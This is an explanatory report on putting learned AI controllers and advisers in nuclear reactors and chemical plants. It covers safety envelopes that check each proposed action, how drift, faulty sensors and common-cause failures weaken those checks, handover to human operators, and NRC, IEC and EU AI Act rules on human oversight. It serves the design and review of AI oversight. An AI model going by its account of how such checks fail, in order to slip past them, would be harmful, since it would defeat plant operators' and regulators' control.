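| Yokogawa's controller | Valves on a working distillation column | Reinforcement learning on a simulator | Almost a year of operation, 40% less steam |
| PUR-1, first stage | An auxiliary rod in a 10 kW reactor | Digital control loop | Small adjustments, size not given |
| PUR-1, second stage | The same rod | Loop with a reinforcement learning model | Small adjustments, size not given |
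| *ISNPS Tech Report 105* | Rods in a simulated microreactor | Reinforcement learning | Within 1.6% of target positions during start-up |
| Lee and colleagues' model | Rods in two reactor simulators | Language model trained on simulated examples | Within 1% of target power in 92% of runs on the first simulator |

None of these tests involved an emergency. Lee and colleagues tested a single power change in normal conditions, and they acknowledge that their results do not yet cover abnormal operation or faulty sensors.

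In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a much broader plan, an AI design for an accelerator-driven reactor system called ADANES (Zaremba, 2026, *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*). One of the design's five layers would control physical equipment. The article reports no test of that layer, so the plan indicates China's intentions but doesn't show what a learned controller can do.

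### How a safety envelope works

Since nobody can test a learned controller in every situation, engineers can limit the harm it could do. In a safety envelope, the learned controller proposes an action, and a simpler program accepts or rejects it. Engineers can verify the simpler program because it only has to check whether an action is safe, not choose the best one. The protection system stays separate, with its own sensors, and shuts the plant down if both programs fail. The column in Japan and PUR-1 kept their protection systems, but neither announcement describes a separate check on each proposed action.

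Consider a column whose liquid level must stay below 90%, the point at which the protection system trips. (The figures are illustrative.) The controller chooses a valve position once a minute. If it chooses badly, the level can rise by up to 3 percentage points a minute, and a backup controller needs two minutes to stop the rise. The checking program accepts a proposal only if

current level + possible rise before the next decision + possible rise while the backup takes effect ≤ trip level.

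At a level of 80%, the sum for the worst proposal is 80 + 3 + 6 = 89, so the program accepts it. At 82%, the sum is 91, so the program uses the backup's valve position instead. The check works regardless of how the learned controller chose its action, provided the level reading is correct and the level cannot rise faster than 3 points a minute.

According to Bye, engineers can test a learned controller for its intended use if they limit its inputs and outputs, and backup safety systems can deal with the consequences if it fails. The safety claim may then depend on those conventional systems. Engineers already know how to test a trip valve and estimate how often it will stick, which is far easier than predicting everything a neural network might do.

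The controller still affects the risk because it influences how often the plant needs protection:

frequency of accidents = frequency of demands on protection × probability that protection fails.

If the protection system fails once in 1,000 demands and the controller causes one demand every ten years, an accident should happen about once in 10,000 years. If the controller causes one demand a year, accidents should be ten times as frequent with the same protection system. A safety case that relies on conventional equipment therefore needs an upper limit on how often the learned controller causes demands. A year without problems at one column would not show that demands occur less than once in ten years.

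The calculation also assumes that the controller and the protection system fail independently. Suppose that 1% of demands come from a bad reading on a sensor they share, and that the protection system never acts in those cases. With one demand every ten years, an accident would then happen about once in 900 years instead of once in 10,000. Bye raises the same concern, asking what criteria show that a system is confined and whether there will be common-cause failures that nobody has thought of.

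PUR-1's history shows how inaccurate measurements can weaken an envelope. On several occasions in 2019 and 2020, the reactor ran above its 12-kilowatt limit because its miscalibrated instruments read too low. NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 28, 2021* describes another occasion, when the reactor may have run at 118% power or more for about four hours. The reactor is so small that the excess was only a few kilowatts, but a checking program that relied on miscalibrated instruments would have accepted the power level each time.

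### Drift inside the limits

A learned controller can stay within every limit and still leave operators less time to respond. Suppose a higher level in the example column lets the controller use more waste heat, so it gradually raises the level from 60% to 75%. The checking program allows this because both levels are well below 90%. If the outlet then jams and the level rises by 2 points a minute, the operators have 7.5 minutes before the trip instead of 15.

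Halden crews took about seven minutes to move to the right procedure in the simple version of the tube rupture. A similar delay at the column would leave almost no time to act. The protection system would probably still keep the plant safe by tripping it, but the operators would have lost their chance to avoid the shutdown.

One remedy is to set an additional limit in minutes. If operators need ten minutes and the fastest likely rise is 2 points a minute, the controller should keep the level at or below 70%. This gives up some of the energy saving and requires engineers to decide which faults operators should have time to handle. The maximum level would also have to change with operating conditions, because the same level leaves less time when the feed rate is higher.

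Lee and colleagues' model shows a different kind of drift. Its training data contained a balanced mix of strategies, some moving one bank (a group of rods that moves together) and others moving two. In use, it relied on a single bank in about 95% of runs. This worked well for one change of power, but in a real reactor repeated changes could push that bank towards the end of its permitted range. Testing isolated changes cannot reveal this problem, because each run starts afresh.

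### Frequent rejections and trips

A strict envelope can cause the checking program to reject acceptable decisions. The example controller makes 1,440 decisions a day. If the program wrongly rejects 0.1% of them, that is about 500 a year. These rejections may be harmless if the backup controller takes over for a minute and then returns control. But if every rejection switches the learned controller off, the operators will have to take over more than once a day on average.

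Operators and managers would then be under pressure to loosen the limits or bypass the check. Unnecessary trips of the whole unit are worse because, as at Toledo, they can upset neighbouring units and require a hazardous restart. Counting rejections could help engineers find the cause early. A steady increase may mean that equipment is wearing out or that the plant has changed since the controller was trained, and both are reasons to retrain the controller or inspect the plant before changing the limits.

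### Why the handover comes at a bad time

Even a good envelope does not settle who runs the plant when the learned controller becomes unreliable. This happens when the plant leaves the range of conditions the controller was trained on, so a cautious design switches the controller off there. But the plant is then also least familiar to its operators and closest to a trip. They may have spent months watching the controller, and, as Bainbridge argued, they are out of practice and have no current picture of the process.

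The column in Japan is an example of the lost practice. Operators no longer have to set the valves by hand, and Yokogawa counts this as a safety benefit because it reduces stress and human error. That is reasonable while the controller works. But the job was manual because it needed experienced judgement, and new operators will have fewer chances to develop it.

It can also be unclear when the controller should stop. Yokogawa defines autonomous control AI as able to handle situations it has not encountered before "to a certain extent". There may be no sharp boundary between the situations it can and cannot handle, and a controller can mask a developing fault while it is still compensating for it.

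Suppose the outlet of the example column slowly blocks. Over 20 minutes, the controller opens the outlet valve from 50% to 100%, which keeps the level at 60%. Once the valve is fully open, the level rises by 2 percentage points a minute. The controller's training covered levels up to 80%.

| Signal to the operator | Minutes after the blockage begins | Minutes left before the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Valve passes 75% open | 10 | 25 |
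| Level passes 65% | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| Level passes 80% and the controller switches off | 30 | 5 |

If the operator needs nine minutes to find the blockage and act, the last signal comes too late and the level alarm leaves just enough time. The valve position gives the best warning, with plenty of time to act, because it shows how much the controller is compensating to keep the level normal.

### Ways to soften the handover

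**Early warning** would alert the operator when the controller's actions become unusual, even if the plant's readings are still good. The best evidence for it is that students running the simulated formaldehyde plant responded faster with the adviser, though they received recommendations as well as warnings. The main drawback is false warnings. The valve might open past 75% on many cold days without a blockage, and operators would soon learn to ignore the warning unless the system also accounted for the weather.

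**A safe holding state** gives the operator time by pausing production. An operator can often hold a distillation column by stopping the feed and returning all the condensed liquid to the top, which keeps the column running without making product. Toledo's hot circulation served a similar purpose. The accident there is strong evidence for entering such a state early, but it is not evidence that a learned controller would recognise the right moment. The decision should therefore depend on fixed conditions, such as a level above 70% with the valve fully open.

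Some plants have no state that is equally safe to leave alone. A large reactor still needs cooling after a shutdown, and freezing the valves in place is safe only if the process would stay steady. The British guidance that safety systems should protect a reactor for about 30 minutes without operator action offers a useful standard. If a plant cannot stay safe on its own for as long as its operators need to respond, an automatic system has to keep working after the learned controller stops.

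**Gradual transfer** moves authority to the operator in stages. The learning controller could stop setting the valves and only choose set points for ordinary controllers, then only suggest set points, stepping down through Yokogawa's three forms. This lets the operator see how the plant responds before taking over completely. It works poorly if a bad sensor caused the problem, because the learning controller would keep using the false reading. During the transfer, the operator may also not know which valves the learning controller still controls. Gradual transfer also needs time, which must come from early warning or a holding state.

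Experiments offer only indirect evidence on how well operators would take over from a learned controller. Students using AutoCAMS had some trouble with manual control after losing the most automated aid, but the researchers removed it between faults, not during one. Bye asks whether people can still intervene after a long period of monitoring but does not answer. A direct test would have licensed crews watch a learned controller for several hours before an unexpected fault took the plant outside the controller's training range. Some crews would take over abruptly, some in stages and some from a holding state. Researchers would compare how long each crew took to make the first correct adjustment and how many wrong adjustments it made.

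Practice is a simpler remedy. If the learned controller at the Japanese column uses 40% less steam than a person, running the column manually for one eight-hour shift a week would raise its weekly steam use by only about 3%. Product quality might also suffer, so the plant could schedule these shifts in calm weather and use a simulator to practice for difficult conditions.

To keep operators alert, Bye suggests having a language model give them good and bad advice in random order, which he calls a "wild idea". This would be reckless with a program that moves real valves, but on a simulator it would resemble training with planted errors, which the AutoCAMS results support.

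A person cannot take over from an automatic controller if the plant changes too fast. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceNukes wins DARPA Fat Cat deal for Kilopower test* describes a US military research programme that plans to demonstrate autonomous control of a small reactor for uses such as space and undersea power. DARPA considers the reactor's rapid changes too complex for human operators to manage on their own. If the controller fails during one of those changes, only another automatic system could usefully take over, by holding the reactor steady or shutting it down.

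## What regulators allow a machine to decide

Engineers can confine a learned controller to a safety envelope, but the owner of a nuclear plant must also convince a regulator that the arrangement is acceptable. In the United States, no general rule lists the decisions a machine may make. The NRC licenses the people at the controls, requires each applicant to justify how it divides the work between people and machines, and judges the design as a whole. Chemical companies make most of the same choices with much less outside review.

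### Who may operate the controls

Only licensed operators and supervised trainees may manipulate a US reactor's controls. The eCFR defines controls as equipment whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction speeds up or slows down. Control rods clearly qualify. For equipment that affects power less directly, such as a feedwater valve, the rules for existing plants require only a licensed operator's knowledge and consent.

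The rule restricts people and does not forbid automation. Protection systems insert the rods without operator action, and many reactors adjust their rods automatically in normal operation. A learned controller that moved rods would therefore probably not break this rule, but the NRC's review of the plant's design and safety analysis would be harder to pass.

The NRC's *Conditions of licenses* bars operators from transferring their licences, so an operator cannot pass one to software. It also limits each licence to a single facility and to the controls the licence names. If advisory software recommends moving the control rods and the operator agrees, the operator is still responsible for the movement.

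### How an applicant justifies the division of work

NUREG-0711 is the guide NRC staff use to review how well a plant's design suits the people who will run it. Broadly, the applicant has to do four things.

1. Identify the functions that keep the plant safe, such as removing heat from the core.
2. Assign each function to people, automatic equipment or both, and record the reasons. This step is called function allocation.
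3. Analyse the tasks left to people, including monitoring the automation and taking over if it fails.
4. Design the staffing, displays, procedures and training around those tasks, then test the result with crews on a simulator.

An applicant that wants a machine to stop feedwater to a steam generator with a broken tube would have to explain why the crew might be too slow, which readings the machine would use, and how the crew would notice and reverse a mistaken shutoff. NUREG-0711 is guidance, so an applicant can use another method if the reviewers accept it.

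The current version dates from 2012, but its main technical basis for function allocation was published in 1983. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who all work for the NRC, looked for a better one. They asked whether the 1983 methods still suit AI and reactors that cool themselves without pumps or operators.

### What the NRC staff found

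The researchers searched three databases with 64 keywords and found 8,729 unique sources. They screened titles, abstracts and full texts, followed up the references in the papers they kept, and ended with 123.

Of these, 48 (39%) used qualitative methods, such as asking experts to sort tasks by the kind of thinking they require. Another 30 (24%) used quantitative methods, which typically model or simulate the work and measure human performance under different allocations. Another 33 combined the two, and 12 fitted none of these categories. Quantitative methods had not become significantly more common over time.

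The researchers significantly weakened their search by dropping any keyword that returned more than 1,000 results, and they give function allocation and levels of automation as examples of topics that large. Following up references added 44 sources but would tend to miss papers that the sources already found did not cite. The researchers also excluded research on driving, which includes many experiments on people taking over from automation. The paper is a preprint that had not been peer reviewed.

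In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published a list of what humans do better than machines and what machines do better than humans. It is the best-known guide to dividing work between them, but few of the sources cited it. Dickerson and colleagues found that the list still influences later methods that give routine work to machines and decisions to people, although advances in technology have made some of its entries outdated.

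| Ability | Better in 1951 | How well this holds in a control room now |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising patterns | Humans | Classifiers can recognise familiar faults quickly but may mislabel unfamiliar ones |
| Recalling relevant facts from a large store | Humans | Software can search decades of plant reports in seconds |
| Responding quickly and repeating routine work | Machines | Still true, as automatic shutdown shows |
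| Improvising | Humans | Still largely true, as most crews in the masked tube rupture found the leak without a written step to guide them |

Even an updated list would be a poor basis for allocating decisions, because it compares abilities in general, whereas the tests of time, evidence, reversibility and cost apply to one decision in one event. For example, a person may judge a broken tube better than a machine does but take too long to find it.

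Of the 123 sources, 111 discussed how to keep people "in the loop", and nearly all of those said that people should keep authority over decisions and that only a human should decide when the risk is high. Taken literally, this advice would rule out the automatic reactor trip, a high-risk decision that machines already make well. In Dickerson and colleagues' own example of a tube rupture, the reactor trips automatically and the operator is the backup. The advice makes more sense for decisions that depend on context and allow time to think.

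The sources also overwhelmingly recommended moderate automation, in which the machine acts after a person approves an action or unless a person vetoes it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of them build on the same two frameworks. The NRC's own simulator experiments showed that the veto arrangement can make people feel more hurried.

### Automation that changes its role during an event

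Every source that discussed keeping people in the loop preferred a dynamic division of work to a fixed one. In adaptive automation, the machine takes on more tasks when the person is overloaded and hands some back when the load falls. Dickerson and colleagues describe a robot that shares an assembly job with a person and, if the person slows down or makes too many errors, takes over more of the work until the person recovers.

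An earlier report found the NRC's guidance adequate for reviewing some aspects of adaptive automation, such as monitoring the automation and detecting its failures. It found the guidance inadequate for reviewing the features that make automation adaptive: the arrangement of the possible roles, the conditions that trigger a change between them, and the operator's shifting responsibilities.

The trigger is probably the hardest part to review. A slowdown may mean that an assembly worker needs help, but a control room operator may have slowed down to check a doubtful reading. If the system then took over the task, it would remove the person most likely to catch the error. Triggers based on heart rate or other bodily signs have a similar problem, because they show strain but not whether the operator's plan is right.

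Frequent switching is another danger. If the workload estimate hovers around the threshold, control of a valve could pass back and forth several times in a few minutes. Designers could prevent this by setting a minimum time between changes, but a reviewer would need evidence that the minimum was short enough for emergencies.

Most of the sources recommended that the human start any change of role, which avoids surprises but gives an overloaded operator another decision to make. For the control room, a fixed plant condition seems a better trigger. For example, the machine could take over feedwater control when the steam generator's water level passes a set value. Crews could learn the rule, and reviewers could test it on a simulator before the plant opened.

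### Part 53 and reactors that need no operator action

Part 53 of the NRC's regulations is its main new rule for advanced reactors. The agency published the final version on 30 March 2026 (NRC, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026), and it took effect on 29 April. Congress had given the agency until the end of 2027 (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). Companies can still choose the older licensing rules.

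Part 53 requires applicants to describe how they assigned safety functions among human action, automation, active safety features, passive safety features and inherent characteristics. Active features need power or an outside signal. Passive features work through effects such as gravity, and an inherent characteristic is a property of the reactor itself, such as a chain reaction that slows as the core heats up. The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines automation as any device or system that does all or part of a task, which includes both simple controllers and neural networks.

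The biggest change is a separate class, called self-reliant-mitigation facilities, for plants whose safety does not depend on operators. The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* lists five conditions.

- The plant meets its basic safety criteria without relying on a person to limit the effects of an accident.
- The risk assessment reaches the same result for the events it covers.
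- The function allocation shows that no safety function depends on human action.
- The safety features cannot credibly be disabled by human error, and no equipment failure would credibly require someone to operate them by hand.
- The analysis finds no human action that is important for keeping several layers of protection.

Three Mile Island would have failed the fourth condition, because the operators disabled a working safety system by throttling injection. The same condition limits the harm an AI adviser could do, because a design would not qualify if wrong advice could credibly lead an operator to shut off cooling and nothing prevented the operator from doing so. People can still defeat passive features in less visible ways. Natural circulation may fail if a maintenance worker leaves a valve shut, as someone did on the backup feedwater lines at Three Mile Island.

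Self-reliant plants still have operators, but the regulation itself licenses anyone who is employed in the post and follows its conditions, so these "generally licensed reactor operators" do not need individual NRC licences. Their company trains and examines them under programmes the NRC approves, and sends the agency their names every year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* requires them to be able to interpret plant data, evaluate an emergency, start a shutdown and direct other staff. They may get very little practice at these tasks, since the plant is designed not to need them.

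Several of the requirements that apply to every plant under Part 53 address the problems that misled the crew in 1979. The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* calls for direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed, and automatic indication of whether safety systems are bypassed or working. Licensed operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they are stationed.

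Part 53 also keeps the requirement for engineering advice. The expert who gives it must be familiar with the plant and have either a relevant degree or a professional engineer's licence. An AI could help that expert but not replace them under this wording.

One provision lets a machine make a routine operating decision on its own. In load following, a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals about demand. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows this if a protection system with cautious set points, an automated control system or a licensed operator can immediately refuse an unsafe demand. Any one of the three is enough, so a company could leave the refusal entirely to software. Emergency departures from the plant's licence still need a licensed person's approval.

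Part 57, a proposed rule for microreactors and other low-consequence designs, would go further, and the NRC lists off-site and autonomous operation among the features the rule would permit. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a fleet of reactors. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the proposal appeared on 1 May 2026, with comments due by 15 June. A storm or a shared software error could leave one operator with emergencies at several reactors, although independent faults would rarely affect two at once.

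### Levels of AI autonomy

The NRC's 2023 AI strategic plan sets out four notional levels of authority that an AI could have in a nuclear plant, above a baseline with no AI.

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Insight | A person, with information that does not affect plant safety or control | Searching old event reports |
| 2. Collaboration | A person, who vets the AI's recommendation and carries it out | A diagnosis aid that names a procedure |
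| 3. Operation | The AI, under human supervision | A learned controller that moves rods while operators watch |
| 4. Fully autonomous | The AI, without human intervention or oversight | An unattended reactor run by AI |

These levels help reviewers prepare for applications, but they don't account for how much the supervisor can do. If a level 2 aid gives a crew 30 seconds to approve a diagnosis and no independent readings to check it against, the aid has nearly as much power over the outcome as a level 3 system.

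In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper on AI that offers principles for developers but sets no new requirements. The regulators say that the scrutiny an AI needs depends on its autonomy and on the consequences if it fails. Considering both is more useful than considering autonomy alone, because a fully automatic program that sorts maintenance reports can do less harm than an advisory system that recommends that a crew stop injection. The regulators also advise developers to build on established nuclear safety practice, since standards for AI in nuclear plants are still immature.

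### The adviser outside a chemical plant's protection system

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety equipment that relies on electronics or software, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants, including chemical plants. Engineers assign each safety function one of four integrity levels. At level 1, equipment that acts only when needed may fail on between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 demands, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults above level 1.

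An adviser that only sends messages to the operator usually sits outside the protection system, so these requirements do not apply to it directly. It can still weaken the plant's safety case if the owner counts on the operator as a layer of protection.

Suppose a fault occurs once in ten years, the operator fails to stop it 1 time in 10, and the safety instrumented system fails 1 time in 100. An accident should then happen about once in 10,000 years. If misleading advice raises the operator's failure rate to 1 in 5, accidents become twice as frequent, even though the safety instrumented system is unchanged. An owner who installs an adviser should therefore recalculate the risk reduction credited to the operator.

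General US safety law offers some protection by requiring plants that handle large amounts of hazardous chemicals to assess changes to their technology, equipment and procedures before making them. A new AI adviser would often count as such a change, but the quality of the assessment depends largely on the company.

US chemical companies also have to plan for a worst-case release, and they may count only passive protection in that analysis. EPA's *What measures qualify as "passive mitigation"?* accepts dikes and containment walls, but not valves, sprinklers or flares, because those need human, mechanical or other energy input. Companies cannot count an AI adviser either. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the analysis gives nobody a reason to examine the AI's advice.

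### Where the EU's AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to regulating the adviser itself. It classifies AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in operating certain critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI that helps protect a nuclear power station would probably count as high-risk because the station supplies electricity, but chemical production is not on the list.

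A chemical plant's AI can still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as some pressure equipment. The duties for listed uses start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start in August 2028.

How the Act applies depends largely on what counts as a safety component. The preamble describes one as equipment that directly protects infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure can function without. An AI that detects a dangerous pressure would fit this description, but a controller like the one on the Japanese distillation column might not, because it runs the process. An AI that advises on diagnosis lies somewhere between the two, and companies have an incentive to describe it as an aid to production.

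Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop the system safely. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

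Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time for human oversight. A regulator could argue that oversight without time to think isn't effective, but a specified minimum would be easier to enforce. In a process plant, a stop button alone wouldn't meet the article's requirement for a safe stop. A learned controller would also need a holding state or a working backup to hand over to.

### What a human in the loop needs

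A human in the loop is a safeguard only if they have the time, information, competence and authority to change the outcome. The accidents and experiments at other plants show how operators can lack each of these.

| Need | What its absence looks like | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A one-minute veto on isolating a steam generator, when Halden crews took about seven minutes to reach the right procedure | The designer |
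| Information | An indicator that wrongly showed a relief valve closed, after which none of seven crews acted within five minutes | The designer and the plant's owner |
| Competence | A simulator that could not show the Three Mile Island crew a rising level with falling pressure | The owner and the simulator's supplier |
| Authority | A crew at Toledo that had the right to stop unsafe work but waited seven minutes for approval of a bypass | Managers |

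If each of these four conditions is present in 90% of events and they are independent, all four are present in only about 66%. A safety analysis that credits the operator with catching 90% of an AI's mistakes would be far too optimistic. Real emergencies may be worse than this estimate, because an alarm flood takes away time and hides information at once.

A regulator could test for all four by asking the applicant to plant wrong advice in simulator trials with ordinary crews. If most crews cannot reject it in time, the regulator should give the human approval step little or no safety credit. The applicant would then have to add a check that does not depend on the crew, reduce the machine's authority or give the crew more time.

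### Who answers for an error

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled. Three Mile Island was one of her examples. An approval button can put an operator in this position, because pressing it is recorded as a human decision even if the operator had ten seconds to decide and one false reading to go on.

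Nuclear law puts most of the formal responsibility on the plant. The company holds the facility's licence and must maintain the staffing and training that the NRC approves. Operators can lose their own licences. Suppliers are harder to hold responsible. According to the copy of Part 53 published by Lexaris, providers of equipment and services may individually face NRC enforcement, but such provisions in NRC rules concern deliberate misconduct, so an honest error in a diagnostic model would probably not qualify.

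International nuclear conventions also make the plant's operating company liable for damage to the public, even if a supplier caused the accident, and the US system has much the same financial effect. Victims can claim compensation without proving who was at fault, but suppliers have less financial reason to prevent mistakes. In the chemical industry, an injured person may be able to sue the supplier directly, and the EU's new product liability law expressly treats software as a product.

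Whoever controlled the missing condition should bear the blame. If the veto period was too short, the designer who set it and the company that accepted it should answer for the error. If the operator was never trained to handle faulty advice, the company should answer for it. An operator who had enough time, a contradictory reading, suitable training and the power to refuse, but who approved the advice without checking it, bears a real share of the responsibility.

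Investigators can make these distinctions only if the plant's log shows what the AI recommended, which readings it used, what the operator could see and how long the operator had to respond. If the log showed only the approval, the operator would always appear responsible.
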